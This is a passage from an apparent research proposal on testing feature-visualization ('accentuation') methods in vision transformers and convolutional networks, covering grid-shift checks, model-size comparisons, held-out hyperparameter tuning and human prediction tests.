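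Another way to check the grid's effect would be to accentuate a photograph, then shift the original by 8 pixels, half the width of a patch, and accentuate it again. Once the shift is undone, the two results should show much the same changes. If the iguana's neck changes in one and the background in the other, the changes reflect the position of the grid more than the feature.

The main experiment should separate size from architecture. It could use small, medium and large transformers trained on the same data, along with convolutional networks of similar accuracy. Including adversarially trained versions would show whether transformers need that training before their accentuations become recognizable. The researchers should choose λ and the regularization layer using one set of photographs and keep them fixed for another. Otherwise, a model might appear to do better only because someone spent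 longer tuning its settings.

Each model should then go through the same tests that would strengthen the case for InceptionV1: comparing activations for misclassified photographs, editing photographs by hand, and asking people to predict which parts matter. Computing time for six models, 100 photographs and three values of λ would be at most about 11 hours at the rate estimated for ViT-L/16, so recruiting participants would probably cost more.

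Flovik's weight edits offer another way to check the pictures. Suppressing a "tower" feature in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed its accuracy on churches, apparently because the network used the feature to recognize older, column-shaped pumps. A researcher could accentuate that feature in photographs of pumps and ask people to predict which photographs the network will misclassify once the feature is suppressed. Repeating the test on a transformer would show whether the pictures reveal what the transformer depends on.
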